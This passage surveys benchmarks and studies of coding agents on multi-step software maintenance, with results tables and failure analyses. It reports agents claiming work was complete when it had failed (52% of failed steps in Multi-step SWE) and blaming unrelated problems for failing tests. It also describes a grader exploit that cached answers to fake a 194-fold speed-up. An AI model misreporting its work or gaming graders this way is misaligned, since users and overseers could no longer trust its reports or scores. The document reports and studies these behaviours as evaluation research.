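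Multiplying the pass rates of the steps still gives the chance of passing all of them, if each rate counts only runs that passed every earlier step. The average pass rate over all steps is too low because it includes steps that follow a failure. A pass rate from isolated tasks may be too high, because code that passes its tests can still contain faults the tests missed or be hard to extend.

### Multi-step SWE: chains of five to fifteen steps

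Multi-step SWE came out in November 2026 and includes much newer models than SWE-Milestone. It has 574 steps across 69 chains, and each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours. The agent starts from an empty or skeleton workspace in 34 chains and from an existing open-source project in the other 35. Each later step starts from the workspace as the agent left it, and a chain counts as solved only if every step passes.

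The chains cover four kinds of work. In 18, the agent makes a library faster, and in another 18 it adds the features of successive releases. In 20, it implements a standard or tool and then updates it through later versions, and in 13 it moves an old application to newer frameworks and languages.

In one of the 20 version chains, the agent first writes a Lua interpreter (a program that runs code written in the language Lua) in Java, working from the Lua 5.1 manual. It then upgrades the interpreter in four steps to Lua 5.5. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changes some results, so the agent has to undo behaviour that was correct two steps earlier. SWE-CI never requires this because its target is fixed.

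Most chains recheck old behaviour at each step and use material that existed before the benchmark, such as Lua's official test suite, which lowers the risk that hidden tests require an unstated function name. Zeng and colleagues also attacked their own graders. In one attack on a cryptography chain, a program stored its answers and returned them when inputs repeated, which made it look 194 times faster. The grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

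Nine models each tried every chain four times. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Attempts that solved the whole chain | Chains solved at least once in four attempts | Steps passed | Attempts that solved a version chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% | 3.8% |
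| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 chains were not solved by any model, including 16 of the 20 version chains. Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is well within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 had passed every step so far in 54.7% of cases in the first fifth of a chain and in 19.2% in the last fifth. For every model, this rate dropped most sharply between the first and second fifths.

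A step in the speed chains passes only if its output is correct and its code beats the reference solution's speed-up. In 88.2% of the failed steps, the output was correct but the code was too slow. A slow function is a much smaller problem for the next step than a wrong one, so these failures provide little evidence about how errors spread.

In one of the longest chains, success declines for reasons that are hard to identify. The agent must implement 14 successive versions of the rules of Ethereum, a blockchain. Of the 36 attempts, 15 passed the first step and 16 passed the second, so at least one attempt passed the second step after failing the first. Between 13 and 16 attempts passed each of the first seven steps, but three to six passed each of the last three. Three attempts passed all 14. The last three versions add difficult cryptography, so the decline could come from accumulated errors,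 harder steps or both. Separating these causes would require running each step from the reference solution, which Zeng and colleagues list as future work.

The agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the models the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway.

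When Opus 5.5 reported no problems, it was wrong 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7. Zeng and colleagues found that agents tended to stop once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a chain of tasks on web page layout, Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but got the sizes of one type of element wrong. The public tests had two checks for that type, compared with 22 in the hidden tests. In successful attempts, agents more often compared their output with an independent program, such as the original application.

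### Steps the size of a release

*SWE-Chain* divides each package's history at its official releases, a boundary that Deng and colleagues rejected as too coarse. It has 12 chains from nine Python packages, with 155 release-to-release steps and 1,660 requirements, or about 11 per step. The chain for the attrs library runs from version 21.3.0, released in 2021, to version 26.1.0, released in 2026, while an average SWE-CI task covers 233 days.

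The agent starts a fresh session for each release because developers often return to a project after time away. It has the code and a new specification, but no memory of the previous upgrade except what it left in the files. This is closer to real maintenance work than SWE-Milestone's single session, and a poor score can't come from a conversation that has grown too long.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, with a precision of 80.6%. The average over nine combinations of model and harness was 44.8%, with a precision of 65.4%. These figures allow each agent one repair per release when its code fails to run properly, for example because of a broken import. Without the repair, average precision was 54.0%. The repair follows a single crash message, which any project with CI would provide.

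*SWE-Chain* defines precision slightly differently from SWE-Milestone. It counts an old test as broken only if the test passed on the agent's previous version and fails on the new one, so an unfixed regression counts against the agent only once. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had a precision of 51.3% before repairs in SWE-Chain and 37.84% in SWE-Milestone. The benchmarks also use different projects, so the counting rule can't explain the whole difference, but it is a reason not to rank the two by difficulty.

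Bundling also makes the specification matter more. On a chain of pytest releases, Opus 4.7 received five versions of the same requirements. With the raw release notes and linked issues, it passed 44.5% of the new tests with a precision of only 8.9%. With a problem statement for each change, plus the expected result and limits on what to change, it passed 66.1% with a precision of 88.1%. GPT-5.5's precision rose similarly, from 9.9% to 92.1%. This is only one chain, but it suggests that agents preserve old behaviour much better when the specification states what must stay the same.

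Release-sized steps are expensive too. Opus 4.7 cost about $150 per chain, or roughly $1,800 for all 12.

### When nobody reports the errors

A real maintainer hears about mistakes from customers and colleagues. *FeatureArc*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tencent, tests agents without that feedback. The paper describes four levels of delegation. At the lowest, the user tells the agent how to fix a failed stage. At the second, the user points out the faulty behaviour, and at the third, the user says only that the stage failed. *FeatureArc* tests the highest level, where the user makes the next request without mentioning earlier work.

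Each of the 73 tasks follows one feature of a real project through 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds another that also waits for the job to finish, and the third lets both accept files. Hidden tests check each stage, and a final set checks the whole feature. The agent keeps the same session throughout and never sees the test results.

Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of features. Checking only the last stage would have missed some failures, because 69 of the 273 runs that passed it failed the test of the whole feature. Of the 525 runs that failed a stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

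In FeatureArc, agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time, and this rate didn't fall in later stages. Since they passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, we would expect them to complete 31% of three-stage features and 22% of four-stage ones. The tasks average 3.6 stages, so the observed completion rate of 28.5% is about what we would expect.

After a failed stage, agents passed only 22.6% of the next stage's tests of new behaviour, compared with 70.2% after a passed one. (The 70.2% happens to match the Multi-step SWE figure.) To control for task difficulty, Wang and colleagues compared different agents on the same stage of the same task, and the rates were still 29.0% after a failed stage and 72.6% after a passed one. Some of that gap reflects skill, because weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage. More direct evidence comes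 from a review of the runs, which found that earlier defects wholly or partly caused 72.9% of the later failures.

Agents overlooked their earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed an error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair. Their own tests helped little, because an agent that has misread a requirement tends to write a test with the same misreading. Of the stages that followed a failure and ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% also passed the hidden tests. When an agent's last test run failed, it blamed an old or unrelated problem in 321 of 367 cases, and it checked in only 23 of those whether the test had already failed on the code it started from.

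FeatureArc and SWE-Milestone count regressions differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about them. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the runs with a working new feature had broken the project's older behaviour, whereas in SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues attribute the ceiling on long projects to regressions. FeatureArc distinguishes between features that were wrong from the start and features that a later edit broke. SWE-Milestone probably counts both as broken once the next milestone begins, so many of its apparent regressions may be early mistakes. Its changes also touch more files, which gives an agent more chances to break something.

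A companion benchmark, FeatureLoop, includes the user again. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 61 tasks in three ways. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. Working in steps therefore isn't a handicap in itself, and the failure reports added 12.5 percentage points.

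Even with the reports, only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after two rounds of correction. Some corrections fixed the reported symptom but left another requirement unmet. Of the requirements that had already been met, 11.4% failed at a later check.

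## SWE-Maintain: does an agent's own code make later work harder?

Agents do worse on the later steps of a sequence, which could be because of their own earlier code or because the later steps are harder. SWE-Maintain, the benchmark in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separates the two causes by running each later task twice, once on code written by human developers and once on the agent's own code.

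An agent's own code could be a worse starting point for two reasons. In the online shop, an agent might add shipping by country and pass every test, but leave `shipping_cost` so tangled that the next change is difficult. The researchers call this code debt. Or the agent might leave the return-label code crashing, so the next task starts from a program that already fails a test, which they call an inherited test failure. An agent needs to write cleaner code to reduce code debt and check its work better to reduce inherited failures.

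### One task, two starting points

SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three tasks, called events, that the project's developers once completed in that order. The comparison works like this:

1. The agent attempts event 1 twice from the same original code.
2. Under developer history, event 2 starts from code that contains the developers' change for event 1, and event 3 from code that contains their changes for events 1 and 2.
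3. Under agent history, event 2 starts from whatever the agent left after event 1, and event 3 from whatever it left after event 2.
4. Hidden tests check the new task in both cases. The hidden tests of the earlier events then show whether the earlier work still functions.

The instruction, model, harness and limits are the same on both sides. Each event starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. In SWE-Milestone, the agent also keeps its long conversation.

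Event 1 is a useful control because both attempts start from identical code, so any difference between them is due to chance. The difference was 1.8 percentage points in favour of the agent-history runs.

The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and kept an episode only if the tests from earlier events still passed after each change, except where a later change deliberately altered the behaviour. So if a test from event 1 fails during event 3, the cause must be the agent's code, not a contradiction in the project's history.

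The tasks are small. The median developer change is 17 lines in one file, and the median project has 1,744 lines of Python. Of the 200 later events, 145 extend, modify or depend on behaviour from earlier in the episode, and the other 55 are independent of it. For 108 of the 300 events, the developers' commit had no usable tests, so the researchers wrote tests from the instruction.

### Most of the loss comes from failures that nobody fixed

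The researchers ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of later events. Agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own history than from the developers' (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points at event 2 to 7.2 points at event 3.

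The gap is larger when the tests of earlier events must also pass. By this measure, agents succeeded in 33.6% of events when starting from developer history and 19.6% when starting from agent history, a gap of 14.0 points. In 346 pairs they succeeded only from developer history, compared with 66 pairs where they succeeded only from agent history. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna, completed all three events in only 24% of episodes.

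The table splits the pairs by the state of the agent's own earlier code when it starts the new task. "Everything passes" means the tests for the new task and for all earlier events pass.

| Code at the start, under agent history | Pairs | Everything passes, developer history | Everything passes, agent history | Gap in points | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later events | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
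| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the agent-history starting points already failed an earlier test. Many of these failures probably came from tasks the agent never got right, rather than features it later broke. Agents solved only about 43% of first events, so about 57% of second events started from failing code. For the overall share to reach two-thirds, close to 80% of third events must have started from failing code.

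In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding event. In 38%, the code ran but behaved incorrectly, and in 26% a name was missing or a function had the wrong signature.

Once a failure was in the code, it nearly always stayed there. Only 1.9% of the events that began with one ended with everything passing. The figure is low partly because the scoring counts an inherited failure against the agent even if it completes the new task. The agent also never sees the hidden tests, so it may not know that a failure exists. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 points less often in these cases, which suggests that inherited failures make later work harder.

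An episode from python_unidiff, a library that reads patch files, shows how. The agent first had to add a helper that reads a patch from a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like a file, but the agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let the main class accept strings as well. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but it reused the line-splitting and failed again when it started from its own.

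### When the inherited code works

In the 647 pairs where the agent's earlier code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. To rule out cases where the agent had accidentally done the next task in advance, the researchers removed 10 such events and 18 that they could not check. Agent history then came out 2.7 points ahead, with an interval from 0.5 points behind to 6.1 ahead. They conclude that agents' debt consists mainly of inherited test failures and that working agent code is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

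The evidence supports this for short sequences of small changes, but the 2.7-point lead is on the stricter measure. On the new task alone, agent history was 1.1 points behind, and the interval includes deficits of up to 3.8 points. The two results differ because agents that started from the developers' code more often broke an earlier test while solving the new task. Perhaps agents find it easier to preserve behaviour they implemented themselves.

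Three events are also too few for a tangled function to cause much trouble, especially in a project of under 2,000 lines. Neither model was among the strongest available in October 2026. A stronger agent would leave fewer failures behind, so its average loss should be smaller. But it would also build more often on its own working code, where any code debt would show.

The researchers tested whether six properties of the earlier change, such as its size or complexity, predicted when agent history would hurt. None did, but there were only 36 such cases, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two properties were linked to better results. When the agent's earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed to modify, the agent was more likely to succeed on tasks it had failed when starting from developer history, and it used fewer tokens. Such successes were also more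 likely when the earlier change had simpler code, but token use did not clearly differ.

Code that passes its tests can still make later work harder. In parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules, the agent had to make the program run under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The project's developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that event and the next. The project's later commits added code that used `xrange`, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third event failed on the agent's version.

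This is real code debt, but the benchmark probably exaggerates it. Developers wrote the later code knowing the replacement existed. If they had been working on the agent's version, they would have seen the error the first time they ran it.

### SlopCodeBench: erosion and verbosity

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how tangled agents' code was. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. The agent writes each program from scratch and then keeps extending it. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure and must build on it at later checkpoints.

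In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third and fourth add smarter matching and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first checkpoint will have to rewrite it at least twice. Each checkpoint starts in a fresh session, and its hidden tests include those from all earlier checkpoints.

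The researchers score the structure of the code with two formulas:

```
mass(f)   = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)
erosion   = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions
verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines of code
```

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, or roughly its number of decisions plus one. SLOC is its number of source lines. Erosion is therefore the share of a program's complexity that sits in a few complicated functions. To measure verbosity, the researchers wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, and they count a line only once even if several rules flag it.

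Suppose the shop's `shipping_cost` has grown to 100 lines with a CC of 16, so its mass is 16 × 10 = 160. Five other functions each have 25 lines, a CC of 4 and a mass of 20. Erosion is 160 / 260, or 0.62. If the agent splits `shipping_cost` into four functions of 25 lines, with CCs of 5, 5, 5 and 4, no function is above the threshold and erosion falls to 0. The code still has the same 15 decision points, so the score can improve greatly without the logic getting simpler.

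Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-maintained Python repositories. The comparison is loose, because the agents wrote small new programs in a few sittings and many of the repositories are mature projects.

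Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes newer models. A checkpoint counts as solved only if all its tests pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. The "new tests only" column leaves out those earlier tests.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints solved | Solved, new tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
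| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 196 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. Its code is now less verbose than the human average but still much more eroded. Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code at the higher effort setting and solved slightly fewer checkpoints, so cleaner code isn't obviously more likely to be correct.

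Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested the link experimentally. After every turn in which an agent changed code, their software sent it a list of the changed functions with a CC above 6 and asked it to simplify them. A control group got the same instructions without measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the lists cut erosion to almost nothing, while GPT-6 Luna's erosion in the control group was 0.70.

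When agents received the complexity lists together with reports on which lines their tests had missed, the share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint changed by −1.7 points (interval −3.6 to +0.1). If eroded code caused later failures, this feedback should have raised the pass rate. The result agrees with SWE-Maintain's finding that poor structure does little measurable harm to the next task.

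However, agents mostly lowered the score by splitting functions, as in the shop example. When the researchers merged single-use helper functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the reduction remained for three of the four models. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of real simplification. Chapados and colleagues expect the benefits to appear in much larger codebases, which nobody has yet tested with this method.

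Orlanski and colleagues gave three GPT models a prompt at the start that asked for clean code and listed bad habits to avoid. The prompt cut erosion by 34% to 58%, but the share of checkpoints the models solved fell by 2.4 points on average, and the code still tended to get worse from one checkpoint to the next.

### Is working in steps itself the problem?

In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap than SWE-Maintain did. Their dataset, SWE-STEPS, has 168 tasks, each a chain of 3 to 11 pull requests from one of six Python projects. They tested agents in three ways. Agents got each pull request separately on clean code, the whole chain one request at a time, or all the requirements at once in a single document. Testing the pull requests separately overstated success by as much as 20 points. Even when agents succeeded, their code was harder to follow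 than the developers' and had more technical debt, according to the analysis tool SonarQube.

The agent's earlier code may account for only part of those 20 points. The agent also carries its conversation from request to request in the one-at-a-time setting, and it has to plan the whole chain itself in the single-document setting. SWE-Maintain changes only the starting code and finds a 5.6-point gap on the new task.

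Another possible cause is that agents cope badly with work that arrives in pieces. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, tested this at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They first looked at 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these, bug fixes and new features made up well under half of the requests, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers also asked the agent to explain code, plan, review and run things.

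Their method, SWE-TaskFlow, turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations. A language model splits each issue into three requests that the agent can act on in turn, without adding or dropping requirements. The repository and final tests stay the same. Four models tried 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks both whole and split. Splitting roughly doubled the cost, but the resolve rate rose for some models and fell for others, by about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Each condition had only three runs and the researchers did no significance tests, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

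The pilot suggests that receiving work in steps does not by itself make agents fail. In FeatureLoop, models even completed more tasks when the requirements came in stages. But SWE-TaskFlow's three requests all belong to one issue, and the agent remembers the earlier ones, so it has a better chance of noticing a mistake than an agent that returns to the project in a new session.

SWE-TaskFlow can also insert questions about how the project's code works, which the four models answered correctly 70% to 83% of the time. With splitting alone, the conversations scored 59.6 out of 100 on the researchers' measure of similarity to the engineers' real sessions. Adding the questions raised the score to 77.8.

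### After the merge

Code in a real project has usually passed some tests, and perhaps a review, before anyone builds on it. These checks would catch many of the failures that carry over in SWE-Maintain, so the faults that remain in real projects are mostly ones that no test covers.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that agents and humans added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, recording when and why later commits changed or removed it. Agents' lines changed at about the same rate as human lines in the same project. The estimate was 11% higher, but the interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher, and projects varied widely.

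Agents' lines did need more repairs. Bug fixes changed them at a 49% higher rate than human lines (interval 5% to 112%). The absolute difference is modest, since bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines within 180 days. Per line of source code, agents also introduced 14% more of the security weaknesses that an automatic scanner detects, and 51% more of the serious ones.

The 49% figure depends on how researchers decide that a commit is a repair. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the design to 854,139 lines from 215 repositories. They also found no significant difference in the overall rate of change, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on the classifier. They report that labels from keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while labels from language models agreed with human labels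 about as well as human labels agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear commits, and their labels matched one author's on nearly all of 100 sampled commits. Their result is a reasonable estimate, but the question is still open.

Statistical choices matter just as much. In 15 of 22 analyses, Rahman and colleagues found that code from Devin, an agent that works without close supervision, changed sooner than human code. Those analyses treated every line as independent. When the researchers accounted for single commits often changing many lines in the same repository, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference.

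Humans seem to do most of the maintenance on agent-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) compared 508 files by agents with 508 by humans in 100 repositories. According to Rahman and colleagues, it found that human developers did about 83% of the maintenance on the agents' files. It also found that later commits mostly extended the agents' files but mostly fixed bugs in the human ones, which is hard to reconcile with a higher repair rate for agents. However, the two studies used different units (files and lines) and classified commits differently.

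The choice of agent may matter more than the choice between an agent and a person. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) sampled 37,623 pull requests and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents studied differed more from each other than agents did from humans.

How a project handles the code may matter too. Xia and Miller found that the relative rate of change of agents' lines was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is only a correlation, and the interval barely excludes no effect. The six project characteristics they examined, including review, together explained 6% of the variation between projects.

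## DepBench: version bumps that break working code

In DepBench, a library changes and the agent has to repair whatever breaks, whereas in SWE-CI a project's libraries stay the same while the agent works. In *Update from Hell* (2026), Luo, He and colleagues built the benchmark from 203 real upgrades in which a version bump broke a working project and a developer had to edit the code to fix it.

Libraries publish so many releases that maintainers often let a bot watch for them. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used bots, open a pull request when a dependency has a newer version. The request usually changes only the version number, so if the new version breaks the project, a person has to fix it. One Dependabot request on GitHub, *build(deps): bump glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.12*, consists mostly of a truncated extract from the library's changelog and a list of recent commits. It does not identify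 which lines of the project's own code will stop working. In a Renovate request on GitHub, the bot changed the proposed version of the same library twice in one day.

Version numbers give some warning of breaking changes. Under a convention called semantic versioning, 8.1.0 means major version 8, minor version 1 and patch 0, and only a new major version may break code that uses the library. Library authors often break this rule. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, that found breaking changes in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases. A later replication found them in 20.1% of non-major upgrades but estimated that only 7.9% of the projects using those libraries would break, presumably because most projects don't use the part that changed.

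### From 4,660 pull requests to 203 tasks

Luo and colleagues searched GitHub for merged pull requests that an update bot had opened and in which a person had also changed source code or tests. The human edit suggests that the version bump caused a problem. The search produced 4,660 candidates in five package ecosystems (the registries and tools that programmers in a given language use to share libraries). After all the checks, 203 remained: 68 in JavaScript's npm and yarn, 65 in Java's Maven, 40 in Go, 20 in Rust's Cargo and 10 in Python.

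This selection makes DepBench's tasks much harder than the average upgrade. In VulnBump, a set of 307 security upgrades, installing the recommended version was enough in 46.9% of cases. DepBench leaves out upgrades that need only installation, so an agent that solves half of the benchmark's tasks could probably handle well over half of a real project's version bumps.

A merged pull request also mixes several kinds of edit, so the researchers split each one into three patches:

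- The manifest patch changes the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies, and the lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package.
- The repair patch holds the developer's changes to the source code.
- The test patch holds changes to tests, to the sample data they use and to their expected results.

A script sorts the edits by file path, and people review the ambiguous ones.

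One of the tasks comes from js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for packaging archived web pages. It uses glob, a library that finds files whose names match a pattern. Dependabot proposed moving glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. In glob 8, a program could import a single object and call its `sync` method. In version 10, a separate function, `globSync`, does the same job. A developer therefore changed two lines of source code in Dependabot's pull request to import `globSync` by name and call it instead of `glob.sync`.

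The developer made the same change in the test file, which also used glob to count files. DepBench hides the repair patch and the test patch from the agent.

### The four-state check

A pull request can contain both a version bump and an unrelated bug fix. To make sure the upgrade is what breaks the hidden tests, Luo and colleagues run every candidate in four combinations of old and new parts and keep it only if all four give the required result.

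| Dependencies | Source code | Tests | Required result | What happens with glob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | old | pass | the project works on glob 8 |
| new | old | new | fail | the old import doesn't work with glob 10 |
| new | new | new | pass | the project works on glob 10 |
| old | new | new | fail | glob 8 has no `globSync` to import |

The all-old combination rules out projects that were already broken or won't run in the test container. Without this check, an agent could fail for reasons unrelated to the upgrade.

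The old source code must fail the tests when run with the new dependencies. This requirement rules out bumps that need no repair and tests too weak to detect the breakage. If no js-wacz test had called glob, the old code might have passed with the new version, and an agent could then have passed by changing only the version number.

With everything new, the tests must pass, which proves that a solution exists. SWE-bench has the same safeguard.

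The unusual combination is old dependencies with new code and new tests. Suppose glob 10 had still accepted the old import, and the developer had only fixed a bug in how js-wacz counts records and added tests for it. The old code would fail those tests and the new code would pass them, as in any bug-fix task. But the new code would also pass on glob 8, so the check would remove the task as an ordinary bug fix.

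This last check makes the benchmark lean towards libraries that changed abruptly. Some libraries introduce a new interface several versions before they remove the old one, which gives their users time to switch. If glob 8 had already offered `globSync`, the repaired code would have run on both versions, and DepBench would have discarded the task. The check therefore filters out the kind of work a maintainer does when acting on a deprecation warning in good time.

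The check can also miss a mixed pull request. If the developer had switched to `globSync` and fixed the counting bug in the same request, with tests for both, all four combinations would still give the required results, because the import error alone would cause the two required failures. The agent would then have to fix a bug not described in its instructions. To catch such cases, a person and a language model review the test patches together and remove the parts unrelated to the upgrade. Luo and colleagues expect this step to become a bottleneck if the benchmark grows.

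The hidden tests also vary in strength. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the developers corrected existing tests to match the new version, and in 60 they added new ones. In 47 tasks, they changed only supporting files such as sample data, which gives weaker evidence that a repair is right.

### Half the tasks, in the best case

The agent starts with the project as it was before the upgrade and is told to move to the new version of the library. It has to edit the manifest, install the new version and repair the code. It can use the internet, because it needs to download packages and because the researchers wanted to see whether it would read the library's documentation. It can reach everything except the project's own repository and the original pull request.

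Luo and colleagues have published two sets of results. In the newer set, from November 2026, ten pairs of model and harness each had one attempt at every task, with a 60-minute limit. The best pair solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%), and 65 tasks were not solved by any pair. In an earlier set, agents had 30 minutes and the best pair solved 104 (51.2%), so the top score did not rise with the longer limit.

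The earlier set shows how the counts differed by model and harness. Copilot CLI is GitHub's command-line agent, and OpenCode is an open-source harness.

| Model | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 104 | 99 | 80 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not run | 83 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not run | 52 | 51 | 53 |

Changing only the harness changed GPT-5.5's score by 16.3 percentage points in this table and by 14.8 points in the November results. The harness made little difference for the other two models. GPT-5.5 scored highest here in Codex, which is made by the same company, but on SWE-bench Verified it scored lower in Codex than in a bare harness. The best harness for a model may therefore depend on the task.

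Each pair attempted each task only once, so some of these gaps are luck. Even if every task were a coin toss, the number solved would typically vary by about seven from one run to the next. The 30-task gap between GPT-5.5's harnesses in November is therefore almost certainly real, while the gaps of one to four tasks for the other models are too small to distinguish from luck. *Who Broke Me?* (2026), a study of upgrades that change a library's behaviour, repeated its whole benchmark three times for this reason. The November results also suggest that the pairs vary a lot in which tasks they solve. Together, the ten pairs solved 138 different tasks, 38 more than the best pair solved alone.

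Ecosystems differed even more than harnesses did. This table also uses the earlier results.

| Ecosystem | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.5 in Codex | Solved by GPT-5.5 in none of the four harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript (npm and yarn) | 68 | 27 | 34 |
| Java (Maven) | 65 | 46 | 11 |
| Go | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| Rust (Cargo) | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Python | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that Java's strict build tools help, because the compiler lists many of the calls that no longer fit the library. JavaScript has no such step by default, so a missed call may fail only when someone runs that line. But Rust's compiler is at least as strict as Java's, and Rust did worst, so compiler strictness can't be the whole explanation. Several Rust tasks involve macros, which are code that writes other code, and fixing one macro can leave another on the library's old rules. Rust also has only 20 tasks,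 so its rate is a rough estimate.

### Three ways to fail

In the November results, the most common label for a failure was incomplete migration (36.5%), meaning the agent found the change but didn't carry it through the whole project. The next most common were wrong output (31.5%), meaning the code ran but gave an answer that doesn't fit the new version, and wrong cause (28.6%), meaning the agent misjudged what had gone wrong.

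Luo and colleagues illustrate incomplete migration with renoglaab, a Go program that works with merge requests, as pull requests are called on the code-hosting site GitLab. The task upgrades GitLab's client library from version 0.161.1 to 1.2.0. The new version stores identifiers as `int64`, a 64-bit whole number, while the old one used `int`, whose size depends on the computer. Go doesn't convert between the two types automatically, so every function that passes an identifier along has to convert it or change its own type.

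GPT-5.5 in Codex used the new type throughout the program and passed. In Copilot CLI, the same model correctly identified the cause but changed only some of the functions. The function that lists merge requests still returned `int` values, so it failed the hidden test, which compared its list containing the number 1 with an `int64` list containing the same number.

This is weaker evidence of a bad repair than it first appears. GitLab's migration guide lets users either change their code to `int64` or convert the values back to `int`. The function is internal to its package, since its name begins with a lower-case letter, and both types hold the same range of numbers on a 64-bit computer, so users of the program would probably notice no difference. The test rejected a choice that the library's makers allow, much like the `get_annotation` task in SWE-bench Verified. A fairer test would have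 checked which merge requests the program found.

The example of changed behaviour is stronger. ArcadeDB, a database, lets users write queries in Gremlin, a language for searching networks of connected data. The task upgrades the Gremlin engine from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. When Java adds one to the largest 64-bit whole number, 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the result silently wraps round to the lowest negative number, and ArcadeDB's old test accepted whatever Java's arithmetic gave. From version 3.8.0, Gremlin stops with an overflow error instead. The hidden test passes only if a query produces that error and the sum still works when the user asks for a type with no size limit.

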